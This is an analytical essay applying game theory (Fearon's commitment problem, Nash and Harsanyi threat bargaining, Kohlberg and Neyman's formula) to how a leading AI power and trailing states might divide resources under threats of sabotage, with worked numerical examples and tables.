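Now suppose that nobody can enforce the deal either. The leader agrees to give the trailing power 32 and keep 68. A few years later, the leader is so far ahead that it can break the deal. Doing so would leave it with 110 and the trailing power with −20. The total would fall from 100 to 90, because taking things by force destroys some of them. The leader prefers 110 to 68, so it breaks the deal.

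A trailing power that expects this also expects to end with −20 if it waits, whatever the leader has promised, and with 0 if it sabotages the leader now. Sabotage has become its best option, so the threat is credible without any binding device. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on states making this kind of calculation.

But the trailing power can no longer use the threat to get a better deal. The leader would promise 32 to avoid the sabotage, and the trailing power would accept if it believed the promise. Since it doesn't, it attacks, leaving the leader with 36 and itself with 0, even though a deal of 68 and 32 would be better for both.

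Fearon set out this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there is normally some peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. He asked why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one. One of his answers is that a rising state can't commit not to use its future strength, so a declining rival may fight while its chances are still good. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, underlies several apparently different explanations of war.

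Whether peace holds depends on how fast power shifts. Suppose two states divide 10 units every year, and next year's units are worth 90 percent as much as this year's. The whole stream is then worth 100. The declining state could get 50 by fighting now. If it waits a year, it can receive at most all 10 of this year's units. After that, the rising state will offer it only what it could then get by fighting. If that amount falls from 50 to 46, waiting is worth 10 + 0.9 × 46 = 51.4, and peace holds. If it falls to 20, waiting is worth 28, and the declining state fights. In this example, a drop of more than about 5.6 in one year makes peace impossible.

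A slowly growing AI lead would therefore leave room for a series of renegotiated deals, but one that became decisive within a year might not, because the leader couldn't hand over enough in time. There are similar cases in history. Some historians think German fear of Russia's growing power was a major cause of the First World War, and Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

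### How much trust a deal needs

The trailing power will usually be unsure whether the leader would abuse its advantage. Suppose it thinks there is some chance that the leader will take everything, leaving it with −20, and that otherwise the leader will keep its word. Sabotage now is still worth 0. The table shows what the trailing power can expect if it doesn't attack:

| Chance that the leader takes everything | No deal | Deal that promises 12 | Deal that promises 32 |
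|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 8.8 | 26.8 |
| 30% | −3.2 | 2.4 | 16.4 |
| 50% | −8 | −4 | 6 |
| 70% | −12.8 | −10.4 | −4.4 |

At 10 percent, the trailing power would rather do nothing than sabotage, even without a deal, so its threat is a bluff. At 70 percent, it attacks even if the leader promises 32. Between those cases, from about 17 to 62 percent with these numbers, the threat is credible and a deal can still prevent the attack, so spoiler capacity can work roughly as it does in Nash's model.

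The leader therefore has two reasons to appear trustworthy. A good reputation makes an attack less likely, and if it is good enough, it also makes the trailing power's threat not credible. A trailing power that wants concessions benefits from appearing somewhat afraid of the leader, so it might exaggerate its fears.

Patell and Guest call the reassurance they suggest for the United States a strategy of restraint. In their model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses *c*. If the rival holds off, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. An aggressive leader gains *V*ᴅ by exploiting it, and the rival loses *V*ʙ, which is more than *c*.

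Their results depend on when the leader pays for its signal:

- A cost that the leader pays whatever it does later proves nothing. An aggressive leader has at least as much reason as a restrained one to avoid a preventive war, so it pays too and exploits its advantage afterwards.
- A cost that the leader pays only if it breaks its word can work, but it has to be at least *V*ᴅ. In the running example, breaking the deal raises the leader's payoff from 68 to 110, so the penalty has to be at least 42.
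- A deposit that the leader gets back only if it behaves well works under the same condition.

A large enough penalty makes both types of leader comply, but the rival doesn't learn which type it faces. In the basic model, no signal reveals the leader's type, because an aggressive leader can always copy a restrained one. A signal can separate the two only under unusual conditions, one of which is that an aggressive leader would rather fight a preventive war than gain an advantage and not use it.

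The penalty also has to hurt after the leader has become much more powerful. Damage to its reputation might matter little to a state that no longer needs other countries' cooperation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. A sum of money that is huge today could be trivial to an economy that AI had transformed.

Governments also change. If there is a probability *p* that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, the rival holds off only if

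*p* ≤ *c*/*V*ʙ.

If being dominated would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, a rival would prefer war to even an 11 percent chance of being dominated. Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance would be very difficult if rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to abuse it. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals are unsure of both, because modest measures might then keep them from attacking. Rivals might also expect to catch up eventually, and then the promise would only have to hold until they did.

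### Why waiting may not protect

The leader might also cause a catastrophe by accident, which would hurt the trailing power as well. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two equally capable states that are racing to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe, and the winner gets a prize *V*, of which the loser receives a fraction *S*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each side *D*. The payoffs are

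first to deploy: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Each side therefore wants to go first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2S)*π*), however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI has an even chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each side 100, and the winner takes the whole prize. Each state would rather go first than second if the prize is above 20, but going first has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 120. With a prize of 60, going first is worth −30 and going second −50. Both would do better if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy than let the other go first. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here 20 to 120, the "suicide region".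 If the catastrophe cost 200, the upper threshold would rise to 220 and the lower one would stay at 20, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

Tan's model doesn't include sabotage, but it suggests why sabotage could be tempting. With a prize of 60, a state that could reliably stop its rival from deploying AGI would rather do that than deploy its own, as long as stopping the rival cost less than 30. If sabotage only delayed the rival, the state would soon face the same choice again.

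The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one state waits, its rival deploys anyway with the same chance of disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let each state choose between racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing for as much safety as possible. A state that pauses and still wins doesn't bring that risk, so its choice affects the chance of disaster. If losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, both states prefer to pause, even without a treaty to enforce it. Racing is most likely when the two states are nearly level.

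In one of their cases, Subversion, the leader pauses out of caution while the trailing state races on because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A cautious leader would therefore have to worry that its rival would exploit its caution. The trailing state can also offer, as part of a deal, not to race while the leader slows down, but the leader would have to believe that promise.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

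The most direct study of this question is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), which examines three scenarios in which states might go to war over AGI. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from gaining one. These are judgements based on scenarios, since there are no past AGI races to learn from.

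According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the RAND study considers the following factors:

- the nature of the expected shift in power
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- what they would cost
- whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable, including the prospect of extreme demands once it is stronger

The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be fast and the first state to build it will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a trailing state has time to adapt and less reason to attack. Clark infers that much depends on whether national leaders come to believe in transformative AGI at all. In the running example, a leader who doesn't believe in it expects 4 from waiting, while one who does may expect −20.

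Fearon doubts that AGI would let any state dominate a nuclear power. To dominate one, a state leading in AI would need either a first strike that reliably destroyed its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to succeed in thousands of steps that nobody could test in advance. A threatened state could add decoys, hide its weapons better, or find ways to deliver them without missiles. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

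If Fearon is right, the outcome of −20 is less likely for China or Russia than for a middle power without nuclear weapons. This reduces the danger of war, but it also weakens their threats of sabotage. A state confident of surviving American dominance in AI has little reason to choose 0 over 4. The threat is most credible from the states that feel most exposed, and many of these can do less harm. An exception would be a nuclear power that believed its deterrent was about to fail.

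That belief could cause a war even if it were mistaken, because, as Mueller points out, leaders act on what they expect AI to do. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. But Mueller notes that China's leaders might not want to stop American progress. They might be content to follow closely behind, expecting to put the technology to better use. Spying would then serve them better than sabotage.

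### What could make a division last?

The simplest solution to the commitment problem is for the leader to give the trailing power something early that the leader can't take back. In the running example, a trailing power that expects to end with −20 will hold off if it first receives at least 20 that it can keep. The leader would give up to 74, because it expects 110 later and would have only 36 after sabotage. If the leader can find only 15 units' worth of things it can't take back, the trailing power attacks.

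It is hard to say which concessions a much stronger state couldn't take back. It might seize money and chips. Knowledge is harder to take back, and once a trailing state has copies of a model, the leader can't be sure of destroying them all, though an old model might soon be worth little.

Giving the trailing power more capability also helps by changing what the leader could do to it later. Suppose the leader shares technology worth 8 units now, and the added strength means that betrayal would leave the trailing power with −5 instead of −20. The trailing power can then count on 3 even if the leader betrays it, which is better than the 0 it gets from sabotage. Securing its agreement with money alone would have taken 20 units. The leader may still refuse, because it would be strengthening a rival that might itself break the agreement.

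Patell and Guest suggest putting computing power in escrow. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This avoids the question of when to return the deposit, since the chips can stay there indefinitely while the United States goes on using them. However, a leader strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be strong enough to take the chips by force. To do so, it would have to overcome its victim and the host at once, before the host could destroy the chips.

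Other methods would limit what the leader's own systems can do. The leader could train its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, or build weapons that work only in response to an attack. It could also arrange for important assets to shut down automatically if it struck first. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But developers can't yet reliably make AI systems refuse certain requests, and a restricted system might help build an unrestricted successor. Patell and Guest also think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the more extreme measures today.

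All of these methods need verification. A rival would have to confirm that the AI systems it knows about have the promised limits and that no others exist. Ruling out hidden systems is particularly hard because it might require tracking a large share of the country's computing power. Verification can also backfire. Tan argues that good monitoring calms a race while both sides are far from AGI, because each can see that it has time. But when one side learns that the other is close to AGI, it may rush to deploy an unsafe system. A trailing power with spoiler capacity might attack instead.

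Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser. In the example with a prize of 60, the suicide region disappears if the loser gets at least 45 percent. That share is far more than the 32 gained through sabotage in the running example, though it comes from a model of two equal rivals who both fear a catastrophe. The guarantee also brings back the original problem, because the winner has to honour it after winning.

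The trailing power could also keep its spoiler capacity to enforce the deal. The leader would pay a share every year, and the trailing power would attack if the payments stopped. Mueller mentions that the United States could even leave its AI infrastructure open to attack on purpose to reassure others, although this only works if rivals believe they could punish it severely enough. The arrangement lasts as long as the capacity does. If both sides know that the leader's defences will make sabotage useless in three years, the trailing power has to expect −20 after that and has a reason to attack in the third year, so the arrangement could delay a war without preventing it.

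### Would the leader strike first?

A trailing power becomes stronger as it builds spoiler capacity, so the commitment problem also applies to the leader. The leader can expect 88 before the capacity exists and 68 afterwards if the threat is credible, so it might want to destroy the capacity before the trailing power finishes it.

Suppose a strike would cost the leader 6 and have an even chance of success. The expected benefit is half of 20, so the leader gains 4 on average by striking. But if there were also a 5 percent chance of a war that cost the leader 100, it would lose 1 on average by striking, so even this small risk of war would be enough to protect the trailing power's programme.

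The two could agree to avoid this. If the capacity would cost 8 to build, it is worth a net 12 to the trailing power, and stopping it is worth 20 to the leader. If the leader paid the trailing power 16 not to build it, both would be better off. But the trailing power would then have to prove it wasn't building the capacity in secret, and the leader might suspect it would have to pay for the same promise again in a few years.

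Mueller includes such strikes among a state's options for protecting its AI projects. The state could attack a rival's offensive capabilities before the rival uses or even develops them. He warns that this could trigger a major war between the United States and China. He also notes that a strike against an imminent attack may be legal, but a merely preventive war usually isn't.

States without nuclear weapons are in more danger. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, before Iran had a weapon, but it has not attacked North Korea, which has many. A middle power that openly began to build spoiler capacity might be treated like Iran. It could work in secret, and cyber capabilities are easier to hide than uranium plants. But a secret capacity earns no concessions, so the middle power eventually has to reveal that the capacity exists, preferably once the leader can no longer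 destroy it. Until then, a suspicious leader may attack a harmless programme by mistake.

The leader can also wait. If it expects to be safe from sabotage within a year, and the trailing power needs two years to finish building its sabotage capacity, the leader has no need to risk attacking. The leader is most tempted to attack if the capacity would be ready shortly before the leader's advantage became secure, which is also when the capacity would be most valuable to the trailing power.

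## What division of the future does the model predict?

In the running example, the trailing power gets 12 percent of the total without threats and 32 percent with the stronger sabotage capacity. It would get even more if it could ruin both sides. If ruin would leave each side with a payoff of 0, and each side values every unit of resources equally, the leader would lose 80 and the trailing power 4. The threat would raise the trailing power's share by half the difference, or 38, from 12 to 50 percent.

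A trailing power able to ruin both sides would get 50 out of 100 however far behind it was. If the leader could get 99.9 alone and the trailing power nothing, a deal without threats would give the trailing power only 0.05, a thousandth as much.

This prediction assumes binding threats and an enforceable deal. It also assumes a lot about what the two sides want. If they wanted different things, the trailing power might get a third of all resources from the same threat, or 1 percent.

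### Half of what?

Nash's product rule gives the same result whatever units each side uses, so economists usually hold that it involves no comparison between people, as the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *thirteen ways to split a cake* explains. The half-net-harm rule, however, subtracts one side's loss from the other's, which looks like such a comparison.

The subtraction makes sense only if the two sides have a common unit. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes how a resource that both sides value linearly can serve as one. If each side values its thousandth galaxy as much as its first, they can measure every threat in galaxies. A galaxy then counts the same for the leader as for the trailing power because the leader can hand it over, even if it benefits one more than the other. Without such a resource, the exchange rate has to come from the bargaining problem itself.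 *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining solution* credits John Harsanyi and Lloyd Shapley with this approach in the 1960s. Shapley compared the resulting weights to currency exchange rates.

So the trailing power gets half of the resources, which may not be half of the welfare. The split also doesn't depend on population. If the leader had 300 million people and the trailing power 10 million, an even split would give each citizen of the trailing power 30 times as much as each citizen of the leader. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* makes the general point that compromises are necessarily weighted by power, even if our intuition is that everyone should have an equal say.

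### How bad is a catastrophe?

The even split also depends on where each side places ruin on its scale. In this example, a payoff of 0 is what a state gets if it survives in peace but receives none of the resources. Most governments would probably think a devastating war much worse than that. If both sides place ruin equally far below zero, they still split the resources evenly. If they don't, the shares can change a great deal:

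| Payoff from ruin (leader, trailing power) | Agreement (leader, trailing power) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| −100, −100 | 50, 50 |
| −60, −20 | 30, 70 |
| −20, −60 | 70, 30 |

In Nash's model, these numbers represent a state's preferences between gambles. A state that places ruin at −100 is indifferent between getting nothing in peace and a coin toss between ruin and getting everything. A state that places ruin at 0 would accept a 99 percent chance of ruin for a 1 percent chance of any share, if the alternative was getting nothing. Few governments seem likely to take that gamble.

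Valuing ruin at zero is more plausible for someone who cares about the very long-term future and values its resources linearly. To them, the lives and wealth of everyone alive today might be tiny compared with what billions of galaxies could hold, so losing those lives and that wealth would add little to the loss of the future. Zero could also fit a regime that cares only about its own survival and expects to fall if it gets nothing. A government that mainly cares about its citizens would value ruin far below zero, which weakens its own threat and strengthens its opponent's.

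Each side therefore has a reason to act as if it could bear a catastrophe better than the other. Neither could fool the other in Nash's model, which assumes full information, but real governments can only guess how much the other side values each outcome.

### Diminishing returns

Now suppose the trailing power gets less out of each extra unit of resources. Let *x* be the leader's share of all resources, so that the trailing power gets 1 − *x*. The leader's payoff is *x* and the trailing power's is √(1 − *x*), which means that the trailing power needs four times the resources to double its payoff. With both fallbacks at zero, Nash's deal maximises

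*x* × √(1 − *x*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − *x*) = *x*, so *x* = 2/3. The leader gets two thirds of the resources and the trailing power one third, although each can reduce the other to zero and neither has a better fallback.

If 1 percent of all resources moves from the trailing power to the leader, starting from an even split, the leader's payoff rises by 2 percent. The trailing power loses 2 percent of its resources but only about 1 percent of its payoff, so the product of the two payoffs goes up. Further transfers keep raising the product until the leader has twice as much as the trailing power.

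In *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, Rausser and Simon (2016) express this as an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which a side's payoff rises when its share rises by 1 percent. A side with a higher elasticity at the current deal is a tougher bargainer. The elasticity is 1 for the leader and one half for the trailing power. If the trailing power's elasticity were a tenth, it would get only an eleventh of the resources.

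The trailing power is also in the weaker position under Zeuthen's comparison of risks. If the leader offers an even split and the trailing power demands 60 percent, the trailing power would tolerate only about a 9 percent risk of ending with nothing, while the leader would tolerate a 20 percent risk.

In Nash's theory, diminishing returns of this kind are equivalent to risk aversion. With square-root payoffs, a state is indifferent between a quarter of the resources for certain and a coin toss between everything and nothing. The standard result is that a more risk-averse side gets a worse deal, which Rausser and Simon trace to Roth (1979) and Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981).

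Such a state also gains less from spoiler capacity. If its own fallback is zero and the leader's is *d*, its share is (1 − *d*)/3, compared with (1 − *d*)/2 if it valued resources linearly. It has to lower the leader's fallback by three percentage points, instead of two, to raise its own share by one.

### A state that needs only 1 percent

A state might want a safe and prosperous future for its people and have no use for resources beyond that. Suppose 1 percent of all resources would satisfy it completely, half a percent would half satisfy it, and its fallback is zero. The leader still wants as much as it can get.

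If the leader's fallback is 0.99, an agreement adds only 1 percent of all resources. The two split this equally, so the trailing power gets half a percent. If the leader's fallback is 0.98, an agreement adds 2 percent, and the trailing power gets 1 percent, which is all it wants. If the leader's fallback is lower still, an agreement adds more, but the trailing power still gets 1 percent and the leader keeps the rest.

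The table compares the trailing power's share of resources for the three kinds of preferences, with its own fallback at zero throughout:

| Leader's fallback | Linear | Square root | Satisfied by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.98 | 1% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 10% | 6.7% | 1% |
| 0.36 | 32% | 21.3% | 1% |
| 0 | 50% | 33.3% | 1% |

Spoiler capacity is useful to the easily satisfied state only while the leader's fallback, the share it could take alone, is above 98 percent. In the running example, the trailing power would have 4 percent even without a deal, so a state that needed only 1 percent would already be content and have nothing to bargain for. It might still want to be able to hurt the leader, but only to stop the leader from taking the state's share.

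The most hopeful case in the model may be a trailing state that wants only a fixed amount of resources, because the leader can satisfy it by giving up very little. This describes a state that wants security and comfort, but not one that wants to be at least as powerful as its rival, since no fixed amount would be enough for it.

### When caution doesn't hurt

Rausser and Simon show that risk aversion weakens a bargainer in Nash's model only if it applies to risks that include a breakdown of the talks or a similarly bad outcome. A side can be very cautious about other risks and still be a tough bargainer.

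For example, suppose the trailing power values resources linearly up to half of the total and has no use for more. If it had that half, it would refuse to risk any of it, however large the prize, while the state with square-root payoffs would accept some of those gambles. But with both fallbacks at zero, the trailing power gets 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for the state with square-root payoffs. Below half, the trailing power has no diminishing returns, so it is as willing as the leader to risk a breakdown for a better deal.

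Risk aversion can even help a side if the deal itself is risky. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that might leave one side worse off than no agreement. If that side is more risk-averse, it needs better terms before it will accept.

A trailing power may doubt the leader's word, because the leader could agree to a deal and later take everything. In the running example, where the fallbacks are 80 and 4, a trailing power that is sure the deal will hold gets 12 with linear payoffs and 11.1 with square-root payoffs. If there is instead an even chance that the leader later takes everything, a trailing power with linear payoffs would accept any promise above 8, and it gets a promise of 24 under Nash's rule. With square-root payoffs, it would accept only promises above 16, and it gets a promise of about 27.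 The state with square-root payoffs, which is more cautious, now gets the better terms, though its chance of losing everything is the same.

Uncertainty about the other side can also reverse the usual result. In Osborne's model of a war of attrition, each side waits for the other to give in, with incomplete information about it. A side can lose, rather than gain, when its opponent becomes more risk-averse, and a bargainer may want to seem more risk-averse than it is. So a trailing power can't be sure that a reputation for recklessness would get it a better deal.

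### Trade between different values

So far the two sides have wanted the same resources, with different intensity. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought consider groups that want different things because their moral views differ. They ask whether trade between such groups, in a world with superintelligence, could lead to a future close to the best possible one.

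They think the gains could be enormous. Some groups might care about our solar system and others about distant galaxies. Some might want their benefits soon, while others would be willing to wait. Groups that don't mind risk could take galaxies that aliens might already have settled, and leave the safer ones to everyone else. Sometimes the same resources could serve two views. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both very happy and very wise. Superintelligent AI could also remove much of what prevents such trades today, by making contracts unbreakable and finding deals nobody would otherwise think of.

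Differences like these can make spoiler capacity almost irrelevant. Suppose each side's payoff runs from 0 for no resources to 100 for everything. The leader gets 90 of its 100 points from nearby resources and 10 from distant ones, while the trailing power gets 10 from nearby resources and 90 from distant ones. If the leader takes everything nearby and the trailing power takes everything far away, each has 90. Nash's rule picks this deal with the usual fallbacks of 80 for the leader and 4 for the trailing power. It picks the same deal if sabotage would lower the fallbacks to 36 and 0, or to 0 and 0.

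The trailing power already has most of what it wants. It could demand some nearby resources as well, but the leader would lose nine points for each point the trailing power gained. With its own fallback at zero, the trailing power would therefore get a better deal only if its threat would push the leader below −720, which is far worse for the leader than having nothing.

### Why linear values gain least

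This kind of trade works poorly between groups that value resources linearly and don't care where or when they get them, because neither has a reason to swap nearby resources for distant ones or early ones for later ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that any compromise would be much better for either group than keeping its own resources if each wants to turn all matter into its own favourite thing and those things have little in common. Views that seem close can be especially hard to reconcile. Two groups that both care most about worship, but of different gods, may have less to trade with each other than either has with a group of environmentalists.

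Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* puts an upper limit on the gains from compromise. If two groups with linear values each own one galaxy, even a compromise that gave both everything they wanted in both galaxies would only double what each has. A hundredfold gain would need a compromise that was nearly ideal for a hundred value systems, and such a compromise probably doesn't exist.

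Larger gains are possible if many parties share some values. Imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values a galaxy filled with copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy filled with something they all value a little, such as flourishing civilisations. If they all switch to the shared good, they get a million galaxies of it, which each person values a thousand times as much as one galaxy of copies. But each would prefer that only the others switch. Two governments bargaining alone are also too few for gains on this scale, unless they divide power widely among their citizens.

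Linear values could also become more common. As people get richer, they satisfy the wants that have diminishing returns and are left with those that don't. The remaining wants might be altruistic, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people could also collect galaxies for their own sake or want larger monuments than their rivals. In the last case, which seems all too plausible for rival states, one side's gain is the other's loss.

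The timing of a deal therefore matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that Nash bargaining today might give many people most of what they want with few resources, whereas people who are already very rich would be much harder to satisfy. Extending the 1 percent example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose 1 percent of resources gives the trailing power 90 percent of its possible payoff, and the remaining 10 percent rises linearly with any further resources it gets. If a breakdown would leave both sides with nothing, the trailing power accepts 1 percent.

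If the trailing power bargains later, when its first 1 percent is safe even if talks fail, it has much less to lose. If its threat could still reduce the leader to zero, Nash's rule would give it 50.5 percent. Its payoff would rise only from 90 to 95 percent of the maximum, but the leader would lose half its resources. A leader facing this kind of rival should want an early deal, provided both sides can trust the deal to last.

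### Destroying good things and creating bad ones

The sabotage in the running example destroys things the leader values. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry more about threats to create things the other side thinks are bad. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Even if Bob complies, he may think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

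The second kind of threat, to create something the leader hates, can be much more powerful than a threat to destroy resources. If the leader cares only about its resources, sabotage can at worst leave it with none. With both sides at zero, the trailing power gets half. But if the trailing power could create something that pushed the leader's payoff to −50 while its own stayed at 0, it would get 75. At −100 it would get everything. The threat of war is partly of this second kind, because war kills people as well as destroying wealth.

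Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that a threatener can usually get more leverage for the same sacrifice by causing specific harms than by destroying or withholding something good. If it withholds 1 percent of all resources, the other side loses at most 1 percent of the value of the best possible future. The loss rises to 100 percent if the threatener uses those resources to make something the other side considers a hundred times as bad as their best use would be good. They add that today's law offers much less protection against threats to withhold large benefits than against threats to cause harm.

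In Nash's model nobody carries out a threat, but in reality someone might. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that some groups could change their own motives, or bind themselves, so that they really would produce what others hate. A commitment race between such groups could end with some of them carrying out their threats.

Even a few such cases could do enormous damage. Suppose executed threats use 1 percent of all resources and the rest goes to good things. If good and bad things count equally, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value, one for the missing good and one for the added bad. If the bad things count 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing. Even a one-in-20 chance that a single threat is carried out and uses a fifth of all resources would average out to 1 percent.

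How much this matters depends on which moral view is right. On some views, value has a ceiling, so that beyond a certain point extra resources add almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether the future would still achieve most of its possible value if executed threats used a small but meaningful fraction of resources:

| Moral view | Would the future be mostly great? |
|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, good can make up for bad, and bad things don't count for much more | Likely |
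| The same, but bad things count for much more | Unlikely |
| Good things have their own ceiling and can't fully make up for bad ones | Unlikely, and the future may be worth nothing or less |
| Value has no ceiling, and bad things don't count for much more | Uncertain |
| Value has no ceiling, and bad things count for much more | Unlikely |

Without these threats, all views except those without a ceiling would get a mostly great future through trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing such threats is worth a serious effort, even if it requires large sacrifices. They also recommend giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy.

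Threats could do harm even if nobody carried them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. A trailing power that wins a larger share through sabotage capacity may use it better or worse than the leader would have. In Nash's formula, a greater ability to do net harm brings a larger share, regardless of how either side would use it.

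## What changes when several states can spoil?

The leader may face several states that could harm its project, but Nash's model covers only two players. In 1963 the economist John Harsanyi extended it to any number of players. He imagined a contest between each possible coalition, or group of players, and everyone outside it. Each side acts as one player and tries to maximise its own total payoff minus the other side's. The minimax value of this zero-sum game is the coalition's threat power.

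Kohlberg and Neyman, who credit the idea to Nash, Harsanyi and Shapley, found a simple formula for the resulting division. With *n* players, each player gets

(*δ*₁ + *δ*₂ + … + *δ*ₙ)/*n*,

where *δ*ₖ is the average threat power of all the coalitions of *k* players that include it. The last term, *δ*ₙ, is the most that all the players can get together. With two players, the formula gives the same shares as Nash's.

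### Three states

Suppose the leader's project is worth 100 to the leader and nothing to two trailing powers, A and B. If nobody interferes, the leader gets the whole 100 without a deal. Sabotage destroys all of it and, for now, costs the saboteur nothing. The coalitions then have these threat powers:

| Coalition | Either A or B can wreck the project | Only A and B together can |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0 | 0 |
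| A | 0 | −100 |
| Leader and A | 0 | 100 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 100 | 100 |

The numbers for B are the same as for A. If A and B can each wreck the project alone, every coalition smaller than all three has a threat power of zero, because one side or the other always includes a spoiler that would rather destroy the project than fall behind. Each state gets (0 + 0 + 100)/3, or one third.

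If only A and B together can wreck it, the leader gets (0 + 100 + 100)/3, or two thirds of the 100. A and B each get (−100 + 50 + 100)/3, or one sixth, where 50 is the average for the two partnerships each could form.

If only one trailing power could wreck the project, it and the leader would split the gains equally. A second independent spoiler would get a third of the gains, taking a sixth from the leader and a sixth from the first spoiler.

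The leader does better when A and B can sabotage the project only by acting together, because it can then protect the project by winning over just one of them. Kohlberg and Neyman get the same numbers for an official who can license only one of two equally profitable projects. The official gets two thirds of the profit because each applicant knows the other could replace it.

The pattern extends to any number of spoilers. Kohlberg and Neyman show that a player's share is also an average over all the orders in which the players could line up. In each order, we take the threat power of the coalition made up of the player and everyone ahead of it. If there are *m* trailing powers and any *k* of them can wreck the project together, the leader's coalition is safe whenever fewer than *k* of them stand behind the leader. The number behind is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *m*, so the leader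 keeps

*k*/(*m* + 1)

of the project. With nine trailing powers, it would keep a tenth if any one of them could wreck the project, half if it took five, and nine tenths if it took all nine.

### The axioms behind the formula

Kohlberg and Neyman prove that this is the only division that satisfies five axioms:

- Efficiency. The players' shares add up to the most they can get together.
- Symmetry. Two players with identical payoffs and interchangeable strategies get the same share.
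- Null player. A player that always gets zero and can't affect anyone's payoff gets nothing.
- Additivity. If the players are in two unrelated games at once, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two.
- Balanced threats. If no coalition short of the whole group can guarantee itself more than the rest, everyone gets the same.

The new axiom, balanced threats, plays the role that Nash's threats play with two players. In the three-state example it gives the one-third split directly, because no coalition can gain an advantage. Kohlberg and Neyman motivate the axiom with the example of an official who might use public authority to shift rewards from one group to another. If the official can't shift any rewards, the authority is worth nothing.

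Additivity is useful for projects that are only partly vulnerable. Suppose either trailing power could destroy 20 of the leader's 100 units and the other 80 were safe. The leader would keep the 80 and a third of the 20, or 86.7 in total, and A and B would get 6.7 each. Since sabotage would probably delay a frontier AI programme rather than end it, shares of this size are more realistic than one third of the total.

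Roger Myerson proposed a different method in *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* (1978). In his model, every set of players chooses a joint threat, and a rule called a settlement function uses all these threats to determine what each player gets. When utility is transferable, two axioms single out one such function, which is closely related to the Shapley value. Kohlberg and Neyman consider both Harsanyi's and Myerson's procedures quite complex, which may be why economists have rarely applied them.

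A little evidence suggests that people bargain somewhat as Harsanyi supposed. Sakurai (1990), in *Modeling Strategic Threats*, compared Harsanyi's measure of a coalition's strength with von Neumann and Morgenstern's older one, which counts only what a coalition can guarantee itself. Harsanyi's was significantly more accurate.

### Why large groups give different numbers

In Kohlberg and Neyman's corruption model, a regulator must approve or block everyone's projects together. The formula explains why the regulator can extract about a quarter of total output. Take a coalition of the regulator and a fraction *x* of the producers. If *x* is below one half, approval would help the other side more, so the coalition blocks the projects and the difference is 0. If *x* is above one half, the coalition approves them and the difference is 2*x* − 1 of total output. The average difference over all values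 of *x* from 0 to 1 is a quarter of total output.

If two regulators can each block everything, they get about 42 percent of the output between them. If they can block only by refusing together, they get one twelfth, which Kohlberg and Neyman give as about 8.5 percent. When there are many regulators and each can block, they get nearly all the output.

These figures would be misleading for a world with one dominant leader, where a single state holds nearly all of what the spoilers can destroy:

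| | Many small producers | One leader |
|---|---|---|
| One spoiler | 25% | 50% |
| Two, and either can block | 42% | 67% |
| Two, and only both together can block | 8.5% | 33% |
| Effect of a cost equal to a fraction *c* of the damage | Share × (1 − *c*)² | Share × (1 − *c*) |

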